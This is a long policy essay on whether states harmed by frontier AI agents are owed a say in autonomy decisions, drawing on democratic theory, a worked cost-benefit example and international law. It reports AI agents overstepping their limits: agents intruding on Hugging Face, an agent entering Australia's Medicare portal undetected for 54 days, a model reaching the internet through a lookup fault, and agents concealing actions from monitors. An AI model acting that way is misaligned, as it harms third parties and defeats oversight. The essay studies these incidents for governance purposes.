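Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, accuse the Panel of presenting corporate misconduct as a technical mystery. They ask why it chose this incident and why it treated the breach as peculiar to agents, when they see a familiar failure of secure design and oversight. In their view, the system did exactly what OpenAI had built it to do: the agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules, so they took harmful shortcuts.

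They also object to the brief's language. One passage suggests that agents "willingly" risked getting no reward for the good of the group, which the agents had called a "sacrifice". Tucker and colleagues reply that an agent's written reasoning reflects only what output is plausible given its training data and the context. On this view, reading motives into the text shifts the blame from the company to the model.

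Tucker and colleagues favor liability as the remedy. They think corporate liability already gives sufficient grounds to act, without relying on contested predictions of catastrophe. The Panel discusses liability but notes that it is difficult to prove what caused the harm, decide what counts as reasonable care, and deal with losses too large for one firm to cover.

Their remaining complaint, that the Panel itself is structurally opaque, has some merit. The Panel publishes the names of its members, donors and secretariat staff. But the Assembly did not require it to publish the members' declarations of interest, and the preliminary report presents a "broad consensus" in which no member has to endorse every point. An official in Dhaka who reads the report cannot tell whether 40 members or 25 supported a finding on loss of control.

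The Panel is not known to have replied. The brief partly answers the critics in a note, which explains that words such as "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour. The note adds that this behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training, evaluation and deployment. The critics think the Panel forgets this note elsewhere, and the "sacrifice" passage supports them. They are less convincing when they write that the system did not technically fail, because OpenAI did not set out to attack Hugging Face. If present training methods tend to produce such behaviour, a company facing full liability would still need to find out how to prevent it.

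The choice of diagnosis matters in practice to an affected state. Liability might give Australia a claim for damages after an intrusion, if a court agreed to hear the case. Shared incident reports and better safeguards might prevent the intrusion, but would leave Australia with nobody to sue if they failed. A government could reasonably want both, but even then it would have no say before a run began.

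### The Geneva session

The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where the Panel presented its preliminary report. All 193 UN member states could attend. The co-chairs' summary counts more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an assessment by three legal scholars, gives more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. FES's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), an event page from a German political foundation, gives around 4,000 from more than 170 countries. The delegation count is probably the best guide to how many governments attended, since the higher figures may include people who did not represent their countries.

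The United States was the important absentee. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, point out that its policies often shape those of smaller and allied countries, so the session could not simply work around it. American industry did take part, and ITU's account quotes Yossi Matias, the head of Google Research, on the need for AI to suit each community. A minister from a small state could therefore meet someone from a frontier company in Geneva, but not anyone from the government with the most authority over that company.

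The President of the General Assembly had appointed two ambassadors as co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. After six months of consultations, the session had four themes, which the United Nations matched to the seven subjects in the resolution:

1. the opportunities of AI and its social, economic, ethical and cultural implications;
2. divides between countries in skills, access and computing power, along with open-source AI;
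3. safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and how different countries' rules can fit together;
4. human rights, with transparency, accountability and human oversight.

Human oversight was thus formally a human rights topic, separate from safety. This makes sense when the concern is an automated decision to refuse someone a pension, but less sense for an AI agent running for days inside a company, where the danger to people abroad comes from a failure of control. In practice, oversight came up under several themes.

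Before the Geneva meeting, Tammsaar had called for "meaningful human oversight" and hoped the meeting would spark AI's "San Francisco moment", IT-Online reports. The phrase refers to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945. In the discussion on safety, according to ITU, panellists said that AI safety systems often lack sufficient human oversight and that safeguards should cover a system's whole life, not only its training. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research studio Digital Futures Lab, said in the discussion on divides that a lack of oversight capacity was among the least-discussed gaps between countries.

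Her remark is perhaps the most relevant to states that build no frontier AI, because a right to examine an agent before a long run would be of little use to a government with nobody able to examine it. ITU's account also records that developing countries need help with evaluations, procurement standards and incident reporting. It mentions no proposal on how long an agent may run unsupervised or whom a company should tell.

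The co-chairs' summary is similarly general. It lists four "areas of emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces, and human oversight is not among them. The four areas are that AI's promise has to be weighed against its risks; that divides in infrastructure and skills persist and need investment; that human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout the life of an AI system; and that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

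The summary has very little legal force. The Assembly invited the co-chairs to draft it but did not ask states to negotiate or adopt it. A government that disagrees with a sentence in it does not have to do anything. The summary also reports only what the co-chairs observed, so it is weaker evidence of agreement than a text that states had approved.

The states' statements suggest that agreement would have been hard to reach. The legal scholars at EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, the large bloc of developing countries, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay mentioned them explicitly. The states also said very little about which forum should keep AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security. The scholars thought only one recurring theme, access to the technology, could produce commitments.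 Timing may explain part of this, since the session ended two weeks before OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. A session in October would probably have spent more time on agents.

Some civil society groups said they had no chance to engage and described consultations as "more monologue than dialogue", according to the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, academics and rights groups. They also felt that the Panel's report led with opportunities and said little about risks in particular local settings. The Initiative reports that participants at a side event complained that UN processes do not show how outside contributions shape the outcome. If governments face the same problem, no one could trace the effect of even a successful speech in Geneva.

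### A forum that cannot bind anyone

Aneja and Gupta credit the Dialogue with shifting attention away from the Western governments that usually dominate such meetings. They mainly object that the UN lacks the institutional or legal authority to turn the talks into enforceable commitments. They also argue that researchers and affected communities have already documented many of AI's harms, so another place to discuss them adds little. They think the Dialogue and the Panel both avoided identifying the companies and governments responsible for them.

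Their proposals would move the Dialogue towards obligations. The Dialogue would separate questions that still need debate from well-established harms, and use those harms to set clear expectations of companies and governments, with mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines. But it cannot give itself the power to impose obligations. A General Assembly resolution does not bind states as a treaty does, and it binds companies even less. Their suggestion that the Dialogue help regulators with practical tools, such as procurement standards and incident-reporting mechanisms, looks more achievable, because any government could adopt these at home without American consent.

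The second session, in New York in May 2027, has a somewhat stronger mandate. Its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" of the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. At that review the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. States that want autonomy decisions among the priorities therefore have a fairly short time to get them included.

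### From a finding to an autonomy decision

The Panel found that more capable agents can be better at concealing their actions. That finding should make the California company considering a four-day unsupervised run less willing to rely on automated monitors. It is much less clear how the finding would reach the people who approve the run.

The official route goes through the Dialogue. At the launch of the preliminary report, the Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that Geneva would begin to "turn science into shared action", according to the United Nations (2026). But the Panel published this finding in September, and the next session is in May. Eight months is long enough for about 60 such runs, one after another. The co-chairs might then include the point in their consultations, governments might agree on it, and the Assembly might take it up in the autumn of 2027. The result would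 be a shared view that agents need better monitoring, which a government with authority over the company would still have to make into a rule. The United States has the most direct authority, and it voted against the Panel's appointment and stayed away from Geneva. The official route fails at this step, and running the Dialogue better would not fix it.

The brief can have a quicker effect through other governments. Officials working on Australia's planned AI law can use it now, without waiting for the UN in New York. The Panel's greatest value to a small ministry may be an assessment that the ministry could not have produced itself, from a source that neither sells AI nor competes to build it. Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, reports that the co-chairs meant the preliminary report as a common baseline for governments everywhere. But an Australian rule would affect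 the Californian run only if the company needed something from Australia, and few other countries could count on even that much leverage.

Bengio attended the Security Council's meeting on AI on 23 September. Unlike the Dialogue, the Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it is unlikely to constrain either country's companies against that government's wishes.

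The company's own staff could also read the brief. This is the fastest route and might change a decision within days. But the finding would only be advice, and the company would not have to explain to the Panel or any government why it disregarded it. OpenAI extended its monitoring after the summer's incidents, but there is no sign that the Panel prompted the change.

All of these routes depend on the Panel knowing what has happened inside the companies. It could write about Hugging Face because both companies and METR had published what they knew. It has no means of finding a case like the Medicare breach itself, so it could not report one that a company kept quiet about.

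## The case that affected states are owed a say

Australia learned of the breach of its Medicare portal because OpenAI chose to send an email. People who think a state in that position is owed more than a courtesy need an argument that holds even if the developer state has agreed to nothing. Democratic theorists, philosophers of freedom, and international lawyers have each offered one. The three arguments support different amounts of say, and the legal argument, which has support from courts, does not extend to a veto.

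### The all-affected principle

The all-affected principle is the claim that those whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Applied to frontier AI, the argument goes like this:

1. People whose interests a decision significantly affects should have some say in it.
2. A decision to let a frontier AI agent run for days without supervision can significantly affect people in other countries.
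3. Those people have no say at present, and their governments are the bodies best placed to speak for them.
4. So their governments should have some say in the decision.

The incidents of 2026 showed that an AI agent can affect people in other countries, although the known harm was small. Philosophers argue mostly about the opening claim, that being affected entitles people to a say, and about which people it covers.

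The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it covers far more people than it first seems to. Suppose the California company is choosing whether to give its agent internet access for the four-day run. The run would affect people in Nairobi only if the agent has access, so their claim to take part in the decision would depend on what the company had already decided. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, the political philosopher Goodin (2007) argued for including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means nearly everyone in the world on nearly every question. Goodin was willing to accept this in principle. His critics reply that theorists wanted the principle to define where one democratic community ends and the next begins, and that it can't do so on his reading.

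This difficulty is part of what philosophers call the boundary problem. A group can't vote on who belongs to it without first knowing who may vote. Gustaf Arrhenius suggests treating democracy as an ideal about the fair distribution of power as well as a method of voting. On that view, one can use the all-affected principle to judge whether one arrangement is fairer than another without holding a worldwide vote on every training run.

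Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey make the principle more manageable by arguing that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. Kenyans have almost no stake in a test on a sealed computer, so they should have almost no power over it. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, defend a version for votes, in which a person's vote counts for more the more the decision affects her compared with other people, whatever voting power she has elsewhere. They contrast it with a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. If states voted that way, Kenya could use all its votes on AI, but a country that had used up its votes on trade would have none left when a dangerous run came up. Proportional weighting avoids this because a country's votes on trade would not reduce its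 say over AI.

It also limits what states can claim. A government has no claim to delay a run that barely affects its people. Because nobody can work out every country's stake in every run, a claim to a say makes most sense for kinds of decision, such as whether agents above a certain capability threshold may work unsupervised with internet access.

### Whether being affected is enough

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick describes a woman who has received marriage proposals from four men. Her choice will deeply affect all four, but none of them is entitled to vote on it. So being deeply affected by a decision does not by itself give anyone a say in it. An AI company could argue that its models are its own and that foreigners with strong feelings about them are in the same position as the four men.

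Nozick is right about the marriage, and I don't think the principle survives the example unamended.

The suitors lose something they hoped for but never had a right to. A hospital in Oslo, by contrast, has a right to its patient records before any agent arrives. Defenders of the principle can therefore narrow it to give people a say only in decisions that endanger what they are already entitled to, such as their lives, their property or a working power grid.

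The narrower principle excludes most economic complaints about AI. Under it, a Kenyan call centre that loses its customers to an American AI agent has no more claim to a say than a rejected suitor does. This limit is tolerable for decisions about AI autonomy, because the main dangers there are intrusion and loss of control.

Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, offers another way to handle the marriage example by separating who may vote from what they may vote on. He argues that in an ideal world there need be no limit on who votes, but there would still be limits on what a vote can settle. One could then say that a marriage is not a matter for voting, however many people it affects. It is harder to say this of an AI run that may enter other people's computers.

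Some democratic theorists prefer the all-subjected principle, under which people should have a say in the laws they have to obey, and it fits existing countries much better. When the US government permits a run in California, it gives no orders to anyone in Lisbon, so under this principle people in Lisbon have no claim to a vote. This is probably the better account of who should vote in elections, and it is a serious objection to giving foreign governments a vote on American AI policy.

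The all-subjected principle explains why anyone who commands others needs their consent, and imposing a risk involves no command. This counts against a claim that affected states must consent, but much less against a claim that they must be warned or heard. A demolition firm gives no orders to the people next door, but it still owes them care and a warning.

### Counting gains and losses abroad

A developer state that considers only the effects on its own people will often accept the wrong level of risk, even if it estimates that risk perfectly. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this happens.

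Suppose a run brings the developer state a gain of 8, whether or not something goes wrong, and a failure would cost it 100. The gain exceeds the state's expected loss as long as the probability of failure is below 8/100, or 8%. Suppose the run also brings other countries a gain of 2, and a failure would cost them 400. For everyone together, the gain is 10 and the possible loss is 500, so the limit should be 10/500, or 2%.

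If the chance of failure is 5%, the developer state expects to gain 8 and lose 5, so it goes ahead. The other countries expect to gain 2 and lose 20. The world as a whole is worse off by 15.

With different numbers, the developer state is too cautious. Suppose the gain is 2 at home and 18 abroad, and a failure does 100 in harm to each side. An agent searching for a malaria drug in a country without malaria might fit these numbers. The developer state would accept at most a 2% chance of failure (2/100), although 10% (20/200) would be justified for everyone together.

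| | Losses mostly abroad | Gains mostly abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Gain for developer state / others | 8 / 2 | 2 / 18 |
| Loss from a failure for developer state / others | 100 / 400 | 100 / 100 |
| Highest failure probability the developer state accepts | 8% | 2% |
| Highest failure probability the others would accept | 0.5% | 18% |
| Highest failure probability justified for everyone together | 2% | 10% |
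| Net result of a run at 5% for developer state / others / everyone | +3 / −18 / −15 | −3 / +13 / +10 |

The argument supports counting outsiders' interests, but it doesn't support caution as such or letting outsiders decide. In the first case, a foreign veto would stop any run with a failure probability above 0.5%, including runs at 1% that would leave the world better off. In the second, the other countries would willingly push the developer state into a run with a 15% chance of failure.

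The example treats a loss of 400 as four times as bad as a loss of 100, which is doubtful if the larger loss includes the collapse of a country. It also assumes a known probability of failure, but nobody knows the probability of a severe loss of control, and the Panel declined to estimate it.

A fair-minded developer state could do this sum without asking anyone, and Anthropic already says it weighs harm to the whole world. But whoever wants to go ahead has a reason to underestimate foreign losses and is badly placed to know them. Officials in Accra know better than anyone in San Francisco which of their hospitals run on old software. The gap is even wider for a company. If a firm keeps 4 of the 8 and can lose at most 20 before it goes bankrupt, it will accept a failure probability of up to 20%.

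### Whether compensation would do instead

An economist might say that foreign governments need no say as long as they are paid for any damage. If the developer state had to cover every loss in the first case, it would weigh a possible bill of 500 against its gain of 8 and would stop once the chance of that loss reached 1.6%. That is close to the right threshold, and foreign governments would not have to take part in the decision.

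For small harms this may well be enough. It works badly when most of the gains go to other countries, because the developer state would pay for their losses without receiving any of their gains. In the second case the developer state would stop at 2/200, or 1%, even further from the justified 10%.

When a harm is very large, there may be nobody able to pay for it, and compensation can't help people who have died. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law, similarly prefers prevention because compensation often can't restore what existed before an accident.

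Anyone who says that compensation is enough is also relying on rules for payment that mostly do not exist yet. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that researchers have made progress on preventing harm from AI but have given far less attention to who should pay afterwards, especially when the harm crosses a border. Even domestic law is unsettled. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* describes a May 2026 discussion paper from a Singapore government agency on responsibility for AI agents, which reached no firm conclusions. A British taskforce published a legal statement in July, but it is non-binding and covers only the private law of England and Wales.

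### Domination

Some philosophers think the wrong begins before any harm. Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of this view, uses the case of a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment and would answer to nobody. Pettit calls this domination. The argument for affected states has the same shape:

1. It is wrong for anyone to hold power over other people's basic interests without a check that those people can use.
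2. Whoever decides how independently frontier AI agents may act holds power of this kind over people in other countries.
3. Those people and their governments have no effective check on it.
4. So they suffer a wrong now, even if no agent ever does them serious harm, and it will last until they have a check.

This argument applies even when the companies behave well, because a company that pauses its training can resume it, just as a kind master can change his mind.

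The argument may justify giving states a say in too many decisions. The US central bank can cause a recession in Mexico by raising interest rates, but few people conclude that Mexico is owed a seat on the bank's board. Defenders can reply that domination is worse when more basic interests are at stake and the people exposed have fewer ways to protect themselves. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim to a say depend on how dangerous frontier AI is, even though it had seemed not to.

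Another difficulty is that a master can direct his power at the slave, whereas OpenAI did not direct its agent at Australia and did not know about the intrusion at the time. OpenAI's conduct looks more like recklessness than mastery. The best reply is probably that the companies deliberately choose how much risk other people will bear, even though they don't choose who bears it.

The check need not be a vote. Goodin (2010) points out in *Global democracy* that votes for everyone came very late within countries. Earlier steps included limits on a ruler's arbitrary power and a duty to answer to others. A comparable first step for AI would be to require developer states to give reasons for their decisions and answer objections from abroad. A small state might gain more from this than from a seat in a body where 192 others can outvote it. Giving every state a veto would let any one government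 dominate the others by blocking a run that would benefit all of them.

### People and their governments

Both arguments so far concern people, but the proposed say would go to governments. If each state had one vote, Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000 people, would count as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Each Tuvaluan would have about 140,000 times the voting power of each Indian, which is hard to reconcile with any version of the all-affected principle. Weighting votes by population would help, and weighting them by stake would fit the principle better, though governments would keep arguing about how to measure a stake. The problem doesn't arise if states are owed only a warning, because warning Tuvalu takes nothing away from India.

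Many governments do not speak for their people. Some hold no free elections, and an elected government may keep quiet about a risk because it wants an AI company to build a data centre in its country. Some might misuse what they learn, for example by using a report on a security flaw to break into a rival's systems. These are good reasons to be careful about what information governments receive and to let independent experts and the public take part.

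These concerns are weaker reasons for telling governments nothing. People under a dictatorship can be harmed like anyone else, and excluding their government doesn't give them a voice. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) partly address this problem by requiring states to inform the public at risk and find out its views.

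### The cases against French nuclear tests

Australia once made an argument close to the domination argument in court. On 9 May 1973, Australia and New Zealand each sued France at the International Court of Justice over French atmospheric nuclear weapons tests in the South Pacific.

The International Court of Justice's interim order in the *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973) records Australia's claim that radioactive fallout landing on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty. Australia also claimed an "independent right to determine what acts shall take place within its territory", including whether its people would be exposed to artificial radiation. This claim does not depend on anyone falling ill, because Australia's complaint was that France had made a choice that belonged to Australians.

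The Court ordered France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on either country while the cases were pending. It held only that it could not assume in advance that Australia's claims fell completely outside its jurisdiction, and it did not endorse them. In his dissenting opinion, Judge Ignacio-Pinto accepted that Australia could invoke its sovereignty against pollution from abroad. But France was also exercising its own sovereignty over the territory where it held the tests, and he doubted that Australia's objection alone could take that right away.

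France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and did not appear. It carried out another series of tests in 1974, then announced that it would hold no more in the atmosphere. The International Court of Justice's overview, *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)*, explains that the Court ended both cases that December because Australia and New Zealand had achieved their aim. The Court never ruled on whether the tests were lawful. Kos's *Interim relief in the International Court* refers to undertakings "supposedly given by France", which suggests some doubt that France had promised anything. Melbourne Law School's *Nuclear Testing and International Law* recounts that New Zealand went back to the Court when France announced underground tests in 1995, but the Court turned it away because the original case had concerned atmospheric tests.

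The cases are therefore weak as precedent. They may have added to the pressure on France, although protests and the option of testing underground probably mattered too. They also match frontier AI imperfectly, because the French state ran the tests and the fallout was predictable, whereas private companies run the agents and most runs harm nobody. A government that tried to bring a similar case against the United States or China would struggle to establish the Court's jurisdiction, since the United States withdrew its general acceptance of that jurisdiction in the 1980s and China has not given one.

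### The no-harm rule

The legal argument relies less on the nuclear cases than on the no-harm rule.

1. A state must take due care to prevent significant harm to other states from activities on its territory, including those of private companies.
2. For a dangerous activity, due care includes assessing the risk and, where necessary, notifying and consulting the states at risk.
3. Some autonomy decisions create a risk of significant harm abroad.
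4. So a developer state must assess those decisions and, where necessary, notify and consult other states about them.

The rule goes back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, in western Canada, whose fumes damaged land in the American state of Washington. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. It required "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. The United States benefited from the rule then but would now have duties under it.

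In 1949 the International Court of Justice stated a broader version in the *Corfu Channel* case, which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships. It held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. The Court's later cases on this duty mostly concerned the environment.

The International Law Commission set out the duty in detail in its 2001 articles. They cover lawful but dangerous activities, including those that will rarely go wrong but could be disastrous when they do, which fairly describes what people fear from frontier AI. The articles have a modest legal status, though. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023) reports that the General Assembly merely took note of them. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous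 activities* lists no treaty based on them.

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' principal court, did the most to strengthen the rule in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The Court applied the duty to greenhouse gases, which come from countless private sources and spread everywhere, and rejected some states' argument that it covers only direct harm from one country to another. It also treated the duty as owed to the whole international community, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains. An advisory opinion does not bind states by itself, but it carries great weight as a statement of what the law already is.

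### What the duty requires

Due care is a duty to try. A state does not break it merely because harm occurs, but it has to do what it reasonably can. In the climate opinion, the United Nations court described several parts of this:

- The state must have laws, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and they must cover private operators.
- It must actively look for scientific information about the danger, and it may not ignore plausible signs of risk because the science is uncertain.
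- It must assess the risk. For climate change the Court allowed general procedures that cover many activities at once, with separate assessments for especially significant ones.
- It must sometimes notify and consult other states in good faith, where an activity creates a risk of significant harm and talking to them is necessary to work out how to prevent it.

States with greater means are expected to do more, and states owe more care as the harm becomes more likely or more serious. The Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of international lawyers, takes a similar approach in a resolution on the environment beyond national borders.

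If these standards applied to AI, the voluntary White House accord would seem inadequate. On climate, the Court said that states may not present their efforts as "an entirely voluntary contribution which cannot be subjected to scrutiny".

The 2001 articles also set out a procedure. The state where the activity takes place notifies the states at risk, sends them its assessment, and waits up to six months for their response before authorising the activity. If they ask for consultations, both sides must look for measures that balance their interests. They weigh the activity's benefits against the possible harm, and also consider the cost of prevention and the alternatives. The Commission's commentary quotes a German court that compared one state's advantage with the other's injury when it ruled on a dispute over the Danube in 1927. The court's comparison resembles the sum in the worked example,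 but without numbers.

A six-month wait before a four-day run would be absurd, so the procedure, like the all-affected principle, could work only for a category of runs or for a model about to cross a capability threshold. The notifying state may also withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, and this exception could cover much of what a foreign government would want to know about a frontier model.

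If the consultations fail, the activity may go ahead. The International Law Commission explains that any other rule would give the states at risk a veto, which a state could exercise by negotiating in bad faith. It cites the *Lake Lanoux* arbitration of 1957, in which Spain failed to establish that France needed Spanish consent to divert water from a shared river system. The state that goes ahead must still take the interests of the states at risk into account, and those states keep their other legal rights, including the right to seek an independent fact-finding commission.

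The law therefore supports informing and consulting affected states, but it does not give them a share in the decision or the power to refuse it.

### How far the rule reaches AI agents

No court has applied the no-harm rule to an AI agent, but scholars have cautiously begun to. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* states that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. On this reading, the duty covers malfunctions as well as misuse, and harm to companies and individuals abroad as well as to states. Staff of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, wrote the article. The organisation's own policy brief also says that governments must prevent cross-border harm from agents, but the two are not independent support for the claim because they come from the same organisation.

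The article identifies two gaps. The first is that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state. The second is that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, and agents can be unpredictable. The no-harm rule avoids the first gap because it concerns the state's own failure to take care, but the second is harder to close. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes whether harm would have happened without some conduct from whether the link was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. In June 2026, Washington might have said that nobody could foresee an OpenAI agent entering a health portal in Canberra. The disclosures of that summer and autumn would make it much harder for Washington to say the same about another such incident.

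The 2001 articles cover only harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences". They might cover an agent that shut down a water plant, but probably not one that copied a list of files.

States also disagree about whether due care is a binding duty in cyberspace. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the present position to two reports by UN expert groups. The 2015 group agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. The 2021 group added that a state counts as knowing of such an act if it is aware of it or has received notice in good faith, and that it has no duty to monitor everything on its networks.

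Other states would get something like a say before a run begins only if AI follows environmental law rather than the cyber norm. Under the cyber norm, Washington had no duty to act on the Medicare breach in June or July, because neither it nor OpenAI knew about the intrusion. Under environmental law, the duty begins once there is a risk, so the question would be what Washington had done beforehand to make companies monitor their agents.

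Luo (2026) tries to combine the two. He is concerned with hostile AI operations that fall short of an armed attack, and argues that governments should manage the risk in advance instead of relying on liability afterwards. Due care would make this a legal duty, which governments would meet by controlling computing power, for example by having cloud companies check who their customers are. Luo calls his central claim modest, and it does not directly cover a company that loses track of its own test. But the same tools would let a developer state see which companies were about to start very large runs, and it would need to know this before it could warn anybody.

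The International Law Commission may eventually clarify the matter. It took up due diligence as a general topic in 2025. Its special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, delivered a first report in April 2026, which leaves room for applying the duty to digital technology. The Commission worked on its prevention articles from 1997 to 2001, so an answer on AI agents could be years away.

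## The case for leaving the decision to developer states

The United States is willing to discuss AI with other governments, but not to give them authority over how American companies build it. The Center on International Cooperation reports that on 23 September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

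### What Kratsios and Milei argued

UN Security Council members disagreed in a debate on 24 September 2025 about whether to centralise the governance of AI or leave it to national frameworks, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. In 2026 Kratsios argued firmly for national control.

His first reason was that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", as quoted in The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. His second was that his government's "primary responsibility" is to make sure that advances in AI benefit American citizens and protect their liberty, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He wanted UN bodies to share best practices so that each country could build up its own capacity.

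On this view, Kenya may regulate AI within its borders, and other countries may help it learn how. India's external affairs minister claimed a similar right at the General Assembly, saying that each nation may shape its own AI ecosystem (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). But Kenya's authority does not extend to a training run in California.

The United States took part in the UN's Geneva dialogue in July, though apparently not at senior level. Brookings records that a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke there about adoption and economic growth, although Aneja and Gupta describe the country as absent.

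Argentina builds no frontier AI, yet its president, Javier Milei, went further than Kratsios. He told the General Assembly that government control of AI innovation means giving some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". According to Jahangir and Hendrix, he instead offered a commitment not to regulate in advance, limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents, and tax incentives.

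Milei's objection applies to a licensing office in Washington as much as to one at the UN. A sympathetic reader could add that rules written before anyone knows what will go wrong are based on guesses, so they may block useful work and miss the real danger. That is a fair worry about detailed technical rules, but a poor objection to a duty to report intrusions, because intrusions have already happened.

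The offer of limited liability is harder to defend, because a claim for damages is the main protection left where a government does not regulate in advance. A Uruguayan hospital harmed by an agent run from Buenos Aires might have no say beforehand and be able to claim only reduced damages.

Argentina also has its own interests. In June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI, and the tax incentives suggest that it hopes to attract AI companies. Argentina is entitled to give up its claim to a say, but doing so would not affect Uruguay's claim.

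### Only developers understand the systems

A company's staff know how an AI agent behaved in earlier runs, how often the monitors missed something and what changed in the latest round of training. The company's home government may know some of this from its own testers. A Peruvian minister asked to approve a four-day run would be guessing or following an ally, so giving Peru a vote would bring politics into the decision without improving anyone's judgement of the risk.

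The Panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, cannot assess a frontier model, which is a strong argument against giving them votes today. But this inability is partly a result of having no access to the models. Britain's AI Security Institute learned to test American models because the companies gave it access. Amodei proposed to the Security Council that states should have evaluation and verification systems to assess frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

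Developers also have a limited understanding of their systems. OpenAI did not know for 54 days that its agent had entered the Medicare portal. If nobody may govern what they do not understand, that rule seems to apply to the company too.

The home government may also know less than the argument assumes. Under Trump's order of June 2026, companies can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. Brookings points out that the order states no purpose for this access beyond identifying which models the order covers. The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in the lead. It gives only a consultative role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose AI centre has evaluation agreements with five developers. It is unclear whether the early access will be linked to those agreements.

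### Decisions have to be fast

If an agent starts attacking a hospital, somebody has to stop it within minutes. OpenAI's stop order takes effect in 35 seconds, and 193 states could not meet and act that quickly.

Delay can also hurt defenders. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Council that his company had used AI to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. The Business Times reports that the company relied on a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. An international body that took months to clear a new model could leave the next victim without the tool it needed. However, no international body had imposed the restrictions on the American tools.

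The reply is that nobody proposes requiring a company to get Norway's permission to stop an agent, and that starting a run is rarely an emergency. Anthropic, for example, has postponed the start of its next main training run by two months. Companies also write their general rules for long runs well before any particular run, so other governments have time to object to them.

Speed is also a good reason to arrange contacts in advance, since OpenAI's email needed nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office.

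### Some details must stay secret

A full account of how an agent escaped can also serve as instructions for repeating the escape. Any company with the same name-lookup fault that let an OpenAI model reach the internet in September would want to fix it before 193 governments heard about it, because some of those governments employ hackers. The United States classifies its process for deciding which frontier models the June order covers.

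Even two governments may struggle to share such information. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that whether a channel between Washington and Beijing lasts would depend on how they protect sensitive details.

But the information that has to stay secret is much narrower than the information an affected state needs. Australia needed to know which server the agent had entered, when and how it got in, and what it took. The flaw was in Australia's own portal, so hiding it from Australia could only have helped an attacker. Security researchers commonly tell the owner of a flawed system first and publish the details after the repair. According to Xinhua, Altman similarly asked the Council for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share information about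 emerging vulnerabilities.

The United States has also agreed to set up an incident channel with China, its main rival, so it would be odd if it didn't trust an ally such as Australia with a warning.

Secrecy is a better reason for withholding test results and technical details before a run. Sending these to every government would be reckless, but a few examiners bound to confidentiality could perhaps see them.

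### Restraint would bind only the careful

Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was "leading now over China by a lot" and would keep it that way, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, calls the lead of American labs the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks, according to the same newspaper's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

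An international agreement meant to make AI safer could make it less safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful developer is six months ahead of a careless rival and plans to spend the whole lead on safety work. The careful developer then loses four months to the agreement's paperwork and waiting, while the rival ignores the agreement. That leaves the careful developer only two months for safety work before the rival catches up.

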